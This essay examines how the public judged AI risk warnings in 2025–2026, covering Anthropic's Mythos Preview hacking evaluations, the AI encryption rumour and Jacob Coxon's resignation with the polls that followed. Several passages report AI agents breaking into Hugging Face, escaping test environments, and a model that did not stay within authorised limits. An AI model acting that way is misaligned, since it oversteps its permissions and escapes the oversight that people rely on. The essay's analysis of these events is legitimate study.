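The message test dates from October 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the resignations and pauses of September 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that people struggle with a danger that has no precedent and no connection to their own lives. The lack of precedent is a smaller obstacle now that a real incident has been in the news, but the lack of connection has hardly changed, since few people have ever had reason to think about Hugging Face. More worry in the polls of September 2026, discussed below with Jacob Coxon's resignation, wouldn't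 show that extinction now moves people to act, because around 60 per cent were already concerned about losing control of AI in 2025 and extinction still came last as a reason to act. Nobody appears to have tested the eighteen messages on a new sample since then, though the original fieldwork took only two days.

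## Claude Mythos Preview: a company warns about its own product

The warnings from Yudkowsky, Soares and *AI 2027* came from people with no AI system to sell. When the company that built a system calls it dangerous, many people assume the warning is advertising, as critics did when executives signed the extinction statement in 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at breaking into computers, which outsiders could test, unlike a claim about extinction.

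### The model OpenAI held back

The standard precedent is GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Newspapers left out this uncertainty and called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Zachary Lipton, who had blamed corporate laboratories for the fuss over Facebook's chatbots, titled his blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues".

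That August two graduate students at Brown University announced that they had built a copy of GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of later warnings have cited GPT-2 as proof that calling a model "too dangerous" is a sales pitch.

OpenAI gained attention, and within months it had set up a profit-making arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. But publicity was probably not its only motive, since a company that only wanted to impress people would hardly have advertised its own doubts. The forecast was wrong about GPT-2, whose prose soon wandered off the subject. It was less wrong about later models, since AI spam and impersonation became common once better models were cheap. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, who explained the decision to reporters, later helped to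 found Anthropic. A listener in 2026 could see them either as people who had raised a false alarm before or as people who had worried about misuse for years.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to the company, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their programs before attackers had a similar tool. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

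Most of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers, and outsiders had to trust its count. For some of the flaws, it published a hash, a short string computed from a document. A hash doesn't reveal the document, but anyone who sees the document later can check that it matches.

Critics noted that Anthropic issued the warning while the press was reporting that it might soon sell shares to the public. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion in February. It was also short of computing power, so it might have had to ration an expensive new model anyway.

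Gary Marcus thought the announcement overblown. He pointed out that some of the most striking attacks, on the Firefox browser, had worked only with one of its main protections switched off. He also argued that Mythos Preview was about as good, on a general index of ability, as one would expect from the steady progress of earlier models. AISLE, a security company, gave small, freely available models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and many of the models found them too. This was a much easier task, because AISLE had already shown the models where to look.

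### What the testers measured

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview and published its results on 13 April. The institute used puzzles in which a model has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier.

The institute had also built a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. The newer version had also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in three of ten attempts,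 which no earlier model had managed. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck, but going from no successes to several on both simulations is harder to explain by chance.

The simulations had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

The institute's results don't contradict Marcus, because he was using a general measure and the institute was measuring only hacking. A model can be exceptional at hacking even if it is an ordinary advance overall. In May the institute concluded that Mythos Preview had beaten an already steep trend on its hacking tasks.

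Some evidence also came from users of the model. Mozilla reported in April that the latest version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla had to fix them, so it had little reason to count harmless oddities as flaws.

By the end of April the institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the network attack, in two of ten attempts. OpenAI was already selling that model to the public, with safeguards. The danger Anthropic described was evidently real, but the company was only slightly ahead of its main rival. How much its restrictions improved safety therefore depends on how many flaws its partners repaired in those few weeks, and on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

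These tests show that Anthropic's description of its model's hacking skill was roughly accurate, which is a reason to give some weight to its next claim of the same sort. None of them was about extinction, and they are much weaker evidence on whether Anthropic is right that future systems could escape human control.

### Criti-hype and regulatory capture

Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, where he complained that critics often repeat a company's boasts in a horrified tone instead of an excited one. For example, social media companies told advertisers that they could steer people's behaviour, and critics warned that these companies could control minds. Neither group checked whether the technology worked that well. The complaint was a fair description of the response to Mythos Preview in the first days of April, when everyone who repeated the alarm was relying on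 Anthropic's account. After the institute published, people could cite a source that didn't sell the model.

A different accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules or agency meant to restrain it to serve its interests instead. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is what normally happens. A large company may welcome a costly safety rule because it can afford the lawyers and a smaller competitor can't.

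In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Clark had said he was both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Sacks blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he believed were hurting start-ups. Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic sold its models to many start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. He added that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

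The exemption is a good answer to Sacks's charge, since a law can't protect Anthropic from companies it exempts. It is a weaker answer to the charge that such laws might slow large competitors that had prepared less for them, but Sacks didn't make that charge. When he discussed Mythos Preview, he said that people had to take the threat to computer security seriously, but he also complained that Anthropic had a history of scare tactics.

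His two remarks are compatible because "it's just marketing" can mean three things, and different evidence bears on each of them:

- The company gains from the warning. Its sales, its share price and the laws it lobbies for are relevant here.
- The company doesn't believe the warning. To judge this, a listener would want to know what its staff say in private, what they said before they had anything to sell, and how much the company spends on precautions.
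- The warning is false. Only a test of the system, or an argument about how it works, can settle that.

People often infer that a warning is insincere or false because someone profits from it. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic example of why this doesn't follow in 1983, when he described who supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because they sold more when the shops were shut. Proving that the bootleggers profited wouldn't have shown that the Baptists were insincere or that drink was harmless.

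Anthropic probably gained from its announcement, which made the company look both powerful and responsible. But there is little evidence that the company was insincere, and the institute's results are strong evidence that the warning was true.

### Sincere but uninformative

A listener could also discount a warning because the speaker believes it too readily. Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* describes a *New York Times* column by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport argued that apocalyptic language from AI leaders doesn't mean they have seen evidence hidden from the rest of us, because rationalists have always talked about AI that way.

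If Newport is right, the people he has in mind aren't marketing cynically, since someone who has expected catastrophe for twenty years isn't pretending. But such a believer, like a salesman, would give the warning whatever the new system could do, so the warning's likelihood ratio would be close to 1. That is a good reason to ignore the tone of an announcement, but not a count of completed attacks.

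Newport contrasted the rationalists with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Singal finds it silly to treat Huang as unbiased, since he has more to lose from public alarm than almost anyone. (Singal discloses that he also has an interest, since he donates to effective altruist causes.) People seldom suspect that reassurance is self-interested, perhaps because it doesn't sound like a sales pitch.

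### What a costly warning looks like

Economists trust a statement more when it would be expensive to make insincerely. Suppose a company expects to lose $2 billion in sales by holding back a model for three months, and values the publicity at $500 million. If it thinks the model is harmless, holding back loses it $1.5 billion. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that releasing the model would cost it $20 billion in damages and lost customers, holding back saves an expected $2 billion, for a net gain of $500 million. The company would therefore hold back only if it believed its own warning, so outsiders can infer from the delay that it does.

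The inference fails if the publicity is worth $2.5 billion, because then both companies would hold back. Even when it works, it reveals only what the company thinks, and the 10 per cent figure could be badly wrong.

Withholding GPT-2 cost OpenAI little by this standard, since it had no customers for the model. Restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic more, though how much depends on whether it had the computers to serve everyone who would have paid. A better example came in September 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Singal took this as an admission by one of the largest AI companies that it might have a problem.

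OpenAI gave up sales and drew attention to a defect in its own work. Only weeks earlier, it had published an account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it already had plenty of publicity about dangerous models. A sceptic can still object that OpenAI ran the tests itself, that nobody outside the company knows how much money it gave up, and that it went on selling the previous model. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company might shelve such a model for purely commercial reasons.

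That last reading makes the decision look more selfish. But a sceptic who thinks customers would have rejected the model for not staying within its limits has already accepted the more important point, that the model didn't stay within them.

Openness can also harm a company, but a company that chooses what investigators see risks less than it appears to. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, but Singal notes that OpenAI restricted what METR could examine. The results of such an investigation deserve more trust on the questions the investigators were free to pursue.

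### The rumour about encryption

The newest case began with a rumour. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in the other. For instance, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but finding the two primes from their product can take a conventional computer longer than anyone could wait. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could find them efficiently. Nobody has built one that powerful, but cryptographers have designed "post-quantum" replacements based on other problems, and governments and companies have been adopting them slowly.

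In November 2026 AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems every few days. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge produced with Claude and announced on 20 November. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By the next day independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs, so nobody had to trust the company. The remaining doubt was whether all the programs could have missed the same error.

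In a blog post on 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that the AI companies held "one or more bombshells" in encryption. He was far less sure what they were. He worried that exact statements might have been mangled as people passed them on, and said he didn't want to spread unverified rumours.

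His post spread one anyway. Three days later the *Guardian* reported that the companies' discoveries might undermine the security of banks and governments within months. The Israeli news site ynet retold the report at length in *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי*, including its cautions. One was that the AI systems might instead have proved that no shortcut for breaking the codes exists, which would make secrets safer than before. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a breakthrough wouldn't necessarily bring chaos the next day.

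The article also shows how silence can encourage a rumour. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy asked on the BBC why nobody was talking about the problem that underlies electronic secrecy, and wondered whether the companies had already solved it and were keeping quiet. He may have been partly right, but people would be just as silent if they had made no progress on the problem.

### Harmless papers and a secret finding

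On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reprints the company's summary. The main result was a method for a quantum computer to solve some lattice problems "asymptotically faster" than before, which means it is faster once the keys are long enough. At the key lengths people use, it was much slower than existing methods.

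An attack that is faster in theory can be useless in practice. As an invented example, suppose an old attack on a key of length n takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n²⁰. The new attack is more than 100 trillion times faster when n is 200, but about 8 billion times slower when n is 100, so anyone with a key that short can ignore it.

Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for current security systems, and more than 20 cryptographers who had seen drafts agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. Many people concluded that the rumour had been nonsense. Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, called it shameful that Anthropic and others had kept the papers secret for weeks, because this had caused unnecessary panic.

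On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had told it about "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The NSA saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged everyone to move to post-quantum methods sooner. That night a group of large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, published a letter making the same request.

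On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards, so people who had dismissed the rumour after reading the papers had refuted the wrong claim. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, people who said that AI had "cracked" encryption were also wrong, and thezvi thinks much of their alarm came from misreading Aaronson.

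### Who believed it

The official warnings got a better reception than most in this history. Google and Mozilla announced within a day that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of encryption. In *Why do AI companies always make their breakthroughs our problem?*, a column for the British radio station LBC, Guyatt accepted the warning but was angry with the people who gave it. He wrote that we would never let a locksmith sell a gadget that opens every door in the country and then put leaflets through our doors telling us to change the locks. He also gave the companies credit for apparently briefing governments before the public.

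A columnist for TechCentral.ie refused to dismiss the security warnings, although he had seen no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI would wipe out life, found much of the talk comical, and thought companies had adopted doom as a selling point. Some predictions of catastrophe were propaganda, he wrote, but that "doesn't mean all predictions are propaganda". He named Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as people he couldn't dismiss so easily.

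The NSA's involvement probably helped. The agency employs cryptographers who could judge the findings, and it sells no AI models. It also breaks codes, so it gives something up when it tells the world to abandon a weak one, though people who already distrust the agency may wonder why it prefers the replacement. The request was modest too. A company can change its encryption without believing anything about AI, because quantum computers might eventually force the change anyway, just as a sceptic could support the asteroid survey for the sake of the astronomy.

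Some of those giving the warning still had something to gain. The two AI companies could expect it to make them look formidable. Matthew Prince, who told people to assume that two of the most common kinds of encryption were affected, runs Cloudflare, which sells internet security. Gongora, in *Digital security*, urges organisations not to wait, and mentions that a colleague at his university has developed an encryption product for the purpose. He also acknowledged that talk of AI breaking codes with conventional computers was unconfirmed.

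If Anthropic and OpenAI mainly wanted to look formidable, they passed up some easy chances. Anthropic played down its lattice results when many people online were ready to believe the worst. When the investor Martin Shkreli joked that there was a proof that would have transformed computer science, OpenAI's Mark Chen flatly denied it. Both companies also said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and they would be unlikely to bring that work forward for a danger they had made up.

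The companies' conduct is decent evidence that they believed the warning. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether it was true, because the companies have not published their methods or said exactly which systems are weak. Two rivals found weaknesses separately, and the NSA took them seriously enough to issue public advice, but independent researchers cannot check the work the way mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The companies could allow such checks with much less risk once most of the internet has replaced the weak systems.

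## Jacob Coxon's resignation: a warning seen by millions

Eleven weeks before the rumour about encryption, a 27-year-old British researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had no discovery to announce and hardly any followers. Within a day the first post had more than 100 million views and a senator was quoting it. People far more eminent than Coxon had been giving the same warning for years without getting a response on that scale.

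### Seven posts and an interview

In the thread, posted on the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon wrote that he had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press were afraid in private. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but he thought that to prevent a global race, governments might need something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

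Accounts differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. The three years cover his time at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said he had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Townhall (2026) repeats a claim by the commentator Jordan Schachtel, based partly on a conference photograph from July, that it was less than two months. The difference matters little, because in either case he left without shares, which Anthropic's staff receive only after six months, and he had learned most of what he knew about training models at OpenAI.

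Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well. This is hard to reconcile with his statement about "the people building AI", since OpenAI employs many of them. Together, the posts support the narrower claim that many people at these companies, especially at Anthropic, fear a catastrophe.

Coxon had already given an interview to the *Wall Street Journal*, which To Vima republished. He told the Journal that things could be out of control "by the end of next year". He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest, but had come to think that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He called it "kind of insane" that engineers in San Francisco were doing this work on their laptops instead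 of in a desert bunker like the Manhattan Project's.

The first post had more than 115 million views on 9 September, according to Axios. It had more than 150 million on 10 September (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*) and 169 million on the morning of 13 September (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). X can count the same person several times, so fewer people than that saw the post.

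### "Jacob is correct here"

When researchers resigned from AI companies in the past, the people who stayed mostly kept quiet. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly within an hour and a half. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

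Open's *'AI could kill us all'* points out that Hubinger was giving his personal estimate, not the company's. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems could improve themselves. Much of the coverage left this out. Cal Newport titled his essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which misrepresented a researcher's fear as a threat from the company.

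More support came on 9 September. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10 per cent was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term", and that most people could die.

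Christiano's statement is probably the most informative of the three because he had changed his mind. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, whereas Hinton had been saying much the same since 2023 and Hubinger worked on the danger professionally. But Christiano had written an early paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, and these men didn't form their views independently. He was also announcing a new position at OpenAI. Semafor places him on its nonprofit's safety team, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* places him on its board and safety committee.

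Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Comparing the two men's texts, paddo found that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon was willing to consider a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's view, Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon, and the agreement changed nothing. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Both men had also recently signed a statement in which more than 1,000 AI researchers asked governments to prepare a way to slow AI down, so their agreement was not new.

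### What Coxon was in a position to know

Coxon made one claim about people and another about machines. The first was that staff at the leading companies privately fear that AI will kill everyone. He had worked with them for three years, and several confirmed it under their own names, so the claim is about as well supported as one about private beliefs can be. Their replies don't show how many staff share the fear, because those who disagreed had less reason to respond and perhaps more reason to stay silent.

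Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone rests on the same argument as before. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that he was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing the companies were hiding. Forlini, who quotes both, wanted screenshots, emails and specific examples. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that it would have to cut corners if the race went on.

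The critics were right that the warning is a forecast and should not be treated as a leak. But demanding documents makes more sense for an allegation of misconduct than for a forecast. If every company followed its own rules perfectly but the rules were inadequate, there would be no incriminating email to publish.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made a more useful criticism in his newsletter Interconnects, because he disputed a step in the argument. *AI 2027* describes AI speeding up its own development enormously. Lambert expects "lossy" self-improvement, with each round bringing less than the enthusiasts suppose, because models are superhuman at some mathematics and programming but poor at intuition and creativity, and because people still have to decide how a company spends its money and computing power. He considers the chance of extinction too low to be worth discussing, but he takes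 seriously the risk of engineered diseases or attacks on infrastructure. A reader replied that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already escaped control without any self-improvement. This is true, though OpenAI did regain control of them.

### Why this post and not the others

In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI, where he had led work on alignment, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post had 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" got about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026) reports these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and also counts Hinton's departure from Google among the precedents. Comparing Coxon with his predecessors helps rule out some explanations of his success.

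Inside knowledge can't be the main reason Coxon's warning reached millions, since Leike and Sharma were insiders too, and Leike was far more senior. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), a former colleague described Coxon to the *Wall Street Journal* as a "normal researcher". Being ordinary may have helped him, because readers could see him as a typical employee rather than someone whose job is to worry about AI, but nobody has tested this.

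The money Coxon gave up can't explain the first day either, because he didn't mention his shares in the thread. Axios first reported the forfeited shares on 9 September, when the post already had more than 115 million views. Leaving before his shares vested may have made him more credible in the interviews that followed, and Forlini credits him for it.

Confirmation by colleagues is a more likely explanation. Paddo thinks it made the difference, because Hubinger turned one man's claim into something close to an admission. The timing fits, and Newport also found the replies more shocking than the resignation. But the post's spread may also have prompted Hubinger and the others to speak up.

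Coxon's own explanation was timing. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he pointed to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had got out of their test environments. Leike and Sharma had no such incident to cite. PBS also linked the thread to OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements, about a week apart, that their models had broken into real computer systems. People who had read about Hugging Face no longer had to rely entirely on imagination to understand the warning.

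Lichtenberg also cites the backlash against data centres as an explanation. Polls had begun to show majorities against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed building one nearby. People who already resented AI companies over electricity bills may have been more willing to believe the worst of them. But this explanation rests only on the order of events, and much else changed between February and September.

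An earlier open letter suggests that the incidents and the confirmation don't fully explain the reaction to Coxon's resignation. In July, after reports that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, signed the letter. They were insiders backing each other up soon after an incident, but the letter didn't get a comparable reaction. This may be partly because the public didn't yet know the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face. The letter's language was also milder. It asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, while Coxon and Hubinger used the word "kill".

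Early reposts by advocates probably helped the thread start spreading. According to Townhall, three people from groups that campaign on AI risk shared it within 15 minutes. Joe Rogan's podcast interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, came out the same day. But advocates also had reason to share the earlier resignations, so their help doesn't explain why this one spread so much further.

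Some of the difference was surely luck. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some of them belonged to one of eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most could end up almost anywhere.

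Small advantages also compound with each round of sharing, as they can for false stories. If people share one post 1.4 times as readily as another, it reaches about 29 times as many people after ten rounds (1.4¹⁰). Coxon's warning got about 28 times as many views as Leike's, but it need not have been nearly that much more convincing.

Lichtenberg draws the right conclusion from research on what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call availability cascades. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so the number of views is no reason to believe Coxon more than Sharma.

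### A setup?

Almost at once, other people asked who had helped him. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the year before, argued on the *All-In* podcast that Coxon had had help. Amuse on X, a newsletter by the conservative writer Alexander Muse, gives the details. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with Coxon at 7.46 pm Eastern time, 18 minutes before he posted his thread, so he must have spoken to the paper beforehand. In 2022 he had received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also funds campaigns on AI risk and has invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, is associated with a fund that recommended grants to organisations whose staff reposted the thread.

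| Accusation | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon planned the publicity | The *Journal* had his story before he posted | That campaigners or politicians directed him |
| Advocates spread the thread together | Three reposted it within 15 minutes | That they knew about it in advance |
| Effective altruists paid for it | His 2022 scholarship, and grants to advocates' organisations | That any of this money bought the resignation or the reposts |
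| Anthropic used it as marketing | The company was preparing to sell shares | That the company wanted or arranged the warning |

As paddo notes, people who leave a job with something to say commonly give exclusive interviews. The quick reposts can also be explained without a plot, because the *Journal* had named Coxon 18 minutes earlier and people who campaign on AI for a living follow the news about it closely. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups his plans that day and asked them to share the thread. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and thinks nobody involved expected the thread to spread so far.

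Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already intending to leave in this way. Muse, who shares most of Sacks's suspicions, admits that the scholarship doesn't prove this. A young man who was sincerely worried about AI would be likely to apply for such a scholarship, and so would someone whom campaigners later planted in a company. The scholarship does show that Coxon, who had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, knew the argument about AI risk long before he saw any model from the inside, so his views didn't come only from what he saw at work.

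Another accusation concerns his honesty. Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, and he answered, "Not at all." On 24 September the online publication Pirate Wires reported that a publicity firm called DEY., which represents many prominent people who warn about AI, had been booking his interviews (copied to the forum Free Republic by SmokingJoe, 2026, in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*). The sources were anonymous, and one claimed that the firm had arranged interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to overlap with the resignation. If they were right, Coxon's answer was misleading at best, and listeners should trust him less about his own conduct, though this would not affect Hubinger's estimate.

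The marketing theory is especially hard to defend here, because Coxon accused Anthropic of irresponsibility and proposed a measure that could have stopped its main work. According to Axios, some people still took Hubinger's reply for deliberate fear marketing, while others thought it a disastrous blunder. In September Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of $2 trillion. It sold its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which fell to $1.3 trillion on the first day of trading, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported. Many things move a share price, so this doesn't prove that the warning hurt the company, but one would hardly expect it if the warning had been highly effective marketing.

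### Who gets treated as an expert

Others criticised the press for trusting AI companies too much. The British magazine *Prospect* found it odd that a junior researcher had set off such a panic, and dismaying that so few journalists asked what qualified him or Hubinger to predict the end of humanity. Reporters seemed to assume that the people who make the technology must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton endorsed the 10 per cent estimate on the programme.

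The linguist Emily Bender, one of the critics of the 2023 pause letter, made a similar complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, enthusiasts and doomers from the industry get a respectful hearing, while everyone else is grouped together as sceptics. Prospect adds that the story of brilliant men with a technology too powerful for others to understand suits the companies, whether they tell it as a promise or a threat.

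This is a sound objection to how many people used Coxon's job title. Building a language model teaches someone how to train one. Whether a future system could take over the world also depends on computer security, biology, economics and how governments behave, and pretraining researchers have no special knowledge of those. The press was less uniform than *Prospect* implies, since the *Guardian* consulted sceptics such as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute on 9 September.

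Prospect is less convincing when it says the real counter-argument is about framing rather than probabilities. A newspaper can frame a story badly even when the danger is real. Someone who rejects the builders' authority still needs a reason to think they are wrong, such as Lambert's doubts about self-improvement.

### What the polls measured

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of the thread. It asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, and whether AI was already good enough for companies to pause its development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 presidential vote.

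| Answer in Politico's poll | All | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| At least a moderate risk (sum) | 63% | 61% | 72% |
| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Carry on | 31% | 40% | 28% |

The Blaze reported that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. That is broadly fair, but the figure includes people who answered "moderate risk", a vague phrase that someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent might choose. Only 37 per cent gave one of the two stronger answers. "Someday" also sets no time limit, while Hubinger was talking about ten years.

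SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) concludes that the events of September raised these numbers, but the evidence doesn't show that. The earlier figure it cites comes from a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A person can see a moderate risk of a house fire without thinking a fire is likely, so more people should choose "moderate risk" than "likely" even if nobody's opinion has changed. To measure Coxon's effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September.

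YouGov interviewed another 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Respondents preferred to slow it down, mainly because they thought the United States had to keep ahead of China and hoped for medical discoveries. Nearly half of Politico's respondents favoured a pause, which sounds more radical, but they could choose only between pausing and carrying on, so anyone who wanted AI to slow down had to pick one of the two.

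People's trust in those who warn was mixed. About half of Politico's respondents said that the AI leaders giving the warnings believed them. People interviewed for CBS News tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. These opinions are compatible, since someone can think an executive is honest about a danger and still not want him in charge of it.

None of this establishes that AI became a major political issue. SmarterArticles argues that it didn't, but the two examples it cites are weak evidence because they predate Coxon's resignation by months. One is a Gallup survey from March, in which AI was missing from Americans' worries because it wasn't among the sixteen subjects Gallup asked about. The other is a London march in February that drew about 300 people. The survey that the AI Futures Project follows is better evidence, but its results, which hadn't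 changed by August, also predate the thread.

### Liberals move, conservatives don't

In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI might cause the end of humanity. By 2026 the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

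It is unclear whether YouGov asked the 2026 question before or after Coxon's thread. The thread could have widened the gap only if it came first, and even then it couldn't account for all of the change since 2023.

The gap of 17 points is larger than the one in Politico's poll, where 72 per cent of voters on the left and 61 per cent on the right saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News found that views on AI didn't closely follow party. The results may differ because comparing liberals with conservatives leaves out people who call themselves moderates, including many Democratic voters. The questions also differed. Concern is partly a feeling, so people who roughly agree on the size of a risk may not be equally worried about it. The widest gap between the two sides in Politico's poll was 14 points, on whether to pause.

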